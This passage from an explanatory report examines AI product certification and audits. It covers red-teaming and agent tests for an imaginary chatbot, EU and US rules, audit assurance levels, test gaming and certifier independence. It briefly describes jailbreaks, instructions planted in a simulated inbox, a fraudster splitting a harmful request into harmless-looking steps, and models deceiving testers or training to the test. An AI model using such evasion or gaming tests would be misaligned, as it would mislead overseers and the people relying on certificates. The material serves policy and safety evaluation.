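| Withdrawal | Cancel the certificate and warn buyers | The same |

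The test method is the weakest step for AI. In the Network's first joint exercise, institutes that wrote their own prompts gave the same model scores up to nine points apart, so with a pass mark of 80, the model would have failed in London and passed in Washington. Surveillance is also harder because a company can change every copy of its chatbot overnight, whereas alarms of one design stay the same once they leave the factory.

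The decision is a separate step because testers who have worked with a company for weeks may be reluctant to fail it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes the same separation for American reviews of AI models, borrowing the idea from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

### Certifying a product, a company or a laboratory

A product certificate covers one product, while a management system certificate covers how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, running internal audits and correcting problems. A company can meet it and still sell a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak. The advantage of a management system certificate is that it doesn't expire every time the company updates a model.

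People can also earn certificates, usually by passing an exam. A certificate shows that someone knows how to do a job, but not that they did it well on a particular day.

An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. Laboratories have to meet ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to validate their methods, estimate measurement uncertainty and compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. Bodies that certify products have to meet ISO/IEC 17065, which bars anyone who took part in an evaluation from deciding on the certificate.

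Accreditation covers only the kinds of work that the accreditation body has examined. A laboratory accredited for multiple-choice benchmarks would have to show separately that it could run a cyber range. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, takes a similar approach to notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to assess products under EU law. It lists codes for the types of AI that these bodies can assess. Generative AI has its own code, while agents fall under the code for emerging technologies.

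### A certificate for one chatbot

Suppose a company wants a certificate for Harbour Assistant 4.2, an imaginary chatbot that can read web pages and send emails. The certificate concerns one kind of misuse, bank impersonation, which the certifier defines as writing or sending messages that pose as a bank to obtain a customer's login details. The certifier could ask for evidence from all four of the institutes' methods.

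| Method | Evidence | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated assessment | 1,000 hidden requests for such messages | With 95% confidence, usable help in under 1% of cases | 3 failures, so the rate is below about 0.8% |
| Red-teaming | Specialists look for a universal jailbreak | None within 20 hours | None found |
| Human uplift study | 300 people write a message with the chatbot and 300 with only a search engine; bank staff grade them without knowing which is which | With 95% confidence, under 10 percentage points more convincing messages | 31% against 30%, with an interval from −6 to 8 points |
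| Agent evaluation | 600 runs in a simulated inbox where a user or a planted instruction asks for such a message | With 95% confidence, sends it in under 1% of runs | None sent, so the rate is below about 0.5% |

The uplift study can reveal a problem that the other tests miss. A fraudster might ask for a polite email about a late payment, then for advice on making it sound urgent, without ever asking for a fake bank message. Neither request would warrant a refusal, but the two answers together could still help the fraudster.

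The number of test requests matters to the company as well as to the public. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but with 1,000 requests it would miss the required confidence by chance more than half the time. With 5,000 requests it would almost always pass.

The certificate might read:

> This certificate covers the web and phone apps of Harbour Assistant 4.2, with the model, instructions, filters and tools listed in Annex A. Between 11 January and 26 March 2027, the product met requirement F-1 on resistance to bank impersonation, in English and French. The certificate does not cover other kinds of fraud, other languages, access by outside software, or attackers who spend more than 20 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. It expires on 30 September 2027, or on the date of any event listed in Annex B, if earlier.

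Annex B would list the changes that end the certificate's validity:

- a new or retrained model, or a switch to a different model for some users
- different standing instructions or looser filters
- a new tool or source of information, or a memory of past conversations
- a published jailbreak that the company has not fixed within a set number of days
- a leak of the hidden requests

Most of these are examples of what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call configuration drift. A small change to the product around a model can make an accurate finding out of date even if the model stays the same. They want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

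The certifier can't rely on the company to report every change, so it could also send the live chatbot 100 hidden requests a day and raise an alarm if the chatbot fails on two or more. If the failure rate is still 0.3%, this would produce a false alarm on about 4% of days, or roughly once a month. If a loosened filter has raised the rate to 3%, the alarm would go off on about 80% of days, and the certifier would have about a 96% chance of catching the change within two days.

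### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for some sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, and safety components of some products that already need outside assessment. A general chatbot like Harbour Assistant would normally be in neither group.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. It says that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities they needed. The EU had made assessment compulsory before enough requirements and assessors were in place. A system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

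Under the EU AI Act, most providers of systems for sensitive uses will assess themselves. A company that sells a hiring tool follows an internal procedure, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, so the tool can comply fully with the Act without an independent check. A provider of biometric systems can also assess itself if it has fully applied the EU's official standards, but otherwise it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

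When a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents, then continues to monitor the management system (European Commission's *Annex VII*). Certificates last up to four years for the sensitive uses and five for the products, and any extension requires a new assessment (European Commission's *Article 44*). The notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time.

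Four years is a long time for AI, longer than UK AISI has been evaluating large language models. But a provider that changes its system substantially needs a new assessment, even if it already has a certificate. The exception is for systems that keep learning after release, whose providers can describe the expected changes in advance. Changes within that description don't count as substantial. This seems a sensible way to handle frequent updates, provided the assessor checks the limits on those changes as carefully as the original system.

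### General-purpose models

Conformity assessment applies to AI systems, while the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Unlike a fixed pass mark, this requirement becomes stricter as the science improves.

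The code's provisions on evaluation cover much of what a certifier would need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model, and must minimise the risk of the model deceiving its testers.

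Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for when the model has already been proven comparably safe and when the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a large loophole while qualified evaluators are scarce. Evaluators should receive access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

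Developers who sign the code can rely on it to show how they comply with the Act, but signing is not a form of certification and creates no legal presumption that they comply.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test these models itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when a company's information is insufficient (European Commission's *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, up to everything the company's own employees can see. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can also make the company switch off logging, so the company can't collect the test questions.

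This is much more than UK AISI or CAISI can insist on. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also request safety measures or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, it can order a company to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

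These are powers of inspection and enforcement. No model needs a certificate from the Commission before release, and the Commission does not endorse a model by examining it and taking no action.

### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. Brundage and colleagues compared this law and New York's RAISE Act with the EU code. They found that the EU code fully covers information security, misuse and unintended behaviour, while the state laws fully cover only information security and partly cover the other two. The code also partly covers social harms such as addiction to AI, which the state laws leave out.

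Three major proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. None of the three has become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have evaluations but no fixed requirement to judge them against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That approval would be a licence, meaning permission from the state, whereas a certificate is only a statement that a product meets certain requirements. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their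 models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would place evaluators inside AI companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time for their deeper tests, since a problem they missed could also affect the next model.

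### How sure does an auditor need to be?

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies instead of certifying individual products. They argue publishing more information would not be enough, because much of the important evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Outsiders also have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. An independent auditor could examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion.

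The researchers focus on companies because a correct finding about one product can still mislead. Harbour Assistant could deserve its certificate while its developer's staff used a more powerful version without filters. Someone might also steal the model from a poorly protected server and run it without safeguards. They note that at least two leading AI companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

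No audit can rule out everything, so they define four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious safety failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
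| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the auditors' own monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks |

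The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At level 1, they largely accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. At level 4, several independent teams would make surprise inspections and take hardware apart to look for tampering. The researchers think governments may eventually need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

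Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for leading AI companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. The top two levels were not yet feasible.

The labels would help readers compare investigations. For example, METR spent six days at OpenAI, whereas a level 1 audit typically takes weeks. But METR could read internal transcripts that many outside testers never see.

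### What buyers and the public would gain

The most immediate benefit of certification would be making products easier to compare. If one laboratory reports that Harbour Assistant helped with fraud in 0.3% of tests and another reports 0.5% for a rival, the difference may come entirely from the questions each laboratory asked. To be certified, both products would have to pass the same test. Buyers who can't read a technical report could at least find out which products had passed.

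Certification would also make someone accountable for the decision. UK AISI offers no warranty of its results, whereas an accredited certifier could lose its accreditation for careless work. Under the AI Act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw a notified body's designation if the national government fails to act, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A certificate can have consequences even where the law doesn't require one. A hospital could require one in a purchase contract and stop paying if the certifier withdrew it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. They also want governments to settle whether insurers can exclude AI risks from their policies, since an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to ask for evidence of safety.

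### Are the methods good enough?

The main argument against certification is that the tests aren't reliable enough to support a yes-or-no decision. The red-teaming requirement for Harbour Assistant illustrates the problem. Suppose specialists need 20 hours on average to break the chatbot, with the same chance of success in every hour. A 20-hour search would then find nothing about 37% of the time, and two equally skilled laboratories that each ran such a search would reach opposite verdicts about 47% of the time.

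A longer test would help only partly. In a 60-hour test, this product would pass 5% of the time, but one that took 60 hours to break on average would pass 37% of the time. Some products will always be close to the limit, and differences in skill between laboratories would cause further disagreements.

Supporters can reply that other industries began with imperfect tests and improved them through use. Certifiers could start with claims that laboratories can already reproduce, such as the failure rate on a fixed set of requests, and report red-teaming results without a pass mark. This approach seems right, but it would exclude many of the claims people care about most, such as that a model can't help build a weapon. The EU's postponement also shows the risk of setting a legal deadline before the standards exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has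 so far published detailed guidance for only one of the four methods that Harbour Assistant's certificate relies on.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. If certification takes ten weeks and the company changes its chatbot every week, customers will never use the version the certifier tested. Requiring ten weeks of tests for every change would also delay security fixes. Matching the checks to the change is more practical. A corrected spelling mistake in the menu might need none, a new filter might need only the automated tests, and a new model would need the full assessment. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose continuous automatic checks of things that change quickly, reviews after major events, and occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

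The company will have a reason to describe a large change as a small one, so the certifier needs to define what counts as large or small and check some of the company's classifications.

### Who pays the certifier?

A certifier that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Even without any dishonesty, the company can shop around. Suppose a chatbot that should fail has a 20% chance of passing at each certifier. If the company tries three and reports only the best result, its chance of getting a certificate rises to 49%. A public register of all applications, including failed and abandoned ones, would expose this practice.

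Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 upwards, a company could not pay for its own audit. A levy on all developers, distributed by a public body, might fund the audits instead.

In the EU, a provider that needs a notified body can generally choose any of them. But when one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission is usually responsible for any third-party assessment. It gives the work to a notified body, and the company pays. Having the Commission choose seems much better, because a certifier gains little by pleasing a company that can't choose it.

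### Training to pass

Once a certificate is worth money, developers will train their products to earn it. If Harbour Assistant's developer teaches the chatbot to recognise every kind of bank impersonation, the public benefits. But if it learns only the style of the certifier's requests, its score will rise without making customers safer.

As with benchmarks, the best defence is to keep the test requests secret and write new ones regularly. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments where the company can't observe the tests, and the Commission's power to switch off logging has the same purpose. But secrecy makes it harder for a company to challenge an unfair failure. The certifier could let an independent expert examine disputed requests, or show them to the company after replacing them.

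A different kind of gaming is harder to prevent. A company that has to protect against ten kinds of fraud but can be certified for only one may move its staff to that one. The certifier could reduce this problem by randomly choosing some of the misuses to test in each assessment.

### Would people misread the certificate?

UK AISI refuses to call any system safe, but many customers would take "certified" to mean safe. Harbour Assistant's certificate doesn't cover other scams, such as fake investments, yet someone who sees a badge in the app may trust its financial advice. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could mislead people even more, because it covers the company's procedures and doesn't require its chatbot to reach a minimum score.

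The usual way to prevent misunderstanding is clearer wording, such as assurance levels and a list of exclusions. This would help professional buyers, but few members of the public will read an annex. A certifier could test whether the public understands the badge by showing it to a few hundred people and asking what it means. If half of them think that the chatbot can't help criminals, the certifier should change the badge or restrict it to contracts and technical documents.

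People also form mistaken beliefs about safety without certificates, and companies already advertise their products as safe. A certificate that made narrow but accurate claims might be an improvement, but it would do harm if it led buyers or officials to stop asking about what it didn't cover.

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The concern is reasonable, because a $300,000 audit that is a minor expense for Anthropic could be a serious one for a start-up. Large companies can also send more experts to the committees that write standards, and may favour tests that their own products already pass.

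Governments can limit the burden by basing requirements on how dangerous a model could be, so that a small firm with a modest product doesn't need an expensive audit. This would not help a small firm with a very capable model, but that firm should probably face the same checks as its larger rivals.

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the risk of capture would then come from the government instead of companies, since the government may want favourable results for its national champions. Capture by either side would be easier to notice if academics, consumer groups and security researchers helped write the standards, and if the reasons for each requirement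 were published.

The concern about industry capture also applies without certification, because companies can already refuse to let UK AISI test their models. This gives them more influence than a seat on a standards committee would.

### Recognition between countries

If Canada certified Harbour Assistant, France might want to avoid repeating the tests. Countries can agree to accept each other's requirements as equivalent, or they can keep their own requirements and agree to accept each other's assessors. The second option is easier because neither country has to change its rules.

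Under *Article 39* of the AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. Under such an agreement, a Canadian laboratory could test against EU rules, and its results would count in France. *Recital 127* encourages the European Commission to seek these agreements, in line with the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization.

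An agreement on safeguard tests like Harbour Assistant's would require arrangements that the Network's members have only begun to develop. Laboratories in both countries would have to test the same products regularly and get results within an agreed margin, and their accreditation bodies would have to inspect one another. The countries would also need a secure way to share transcripts and hidden requests, and they would have to agree on what each government may keep secret. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, which shows how quickly a government can interrupt this kind of cooperation.

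Recognition could be partial. Kenya could accept the Canadian results for English and run its own tests in Kiswahili, since the joint exercises found that models and agents can behave differently in different languages. It would also need to hear promptly if the Canadian certifier withdrew the certificate, for example because of a new jailbreak, so that people in Kenya didn't keep relying on it.
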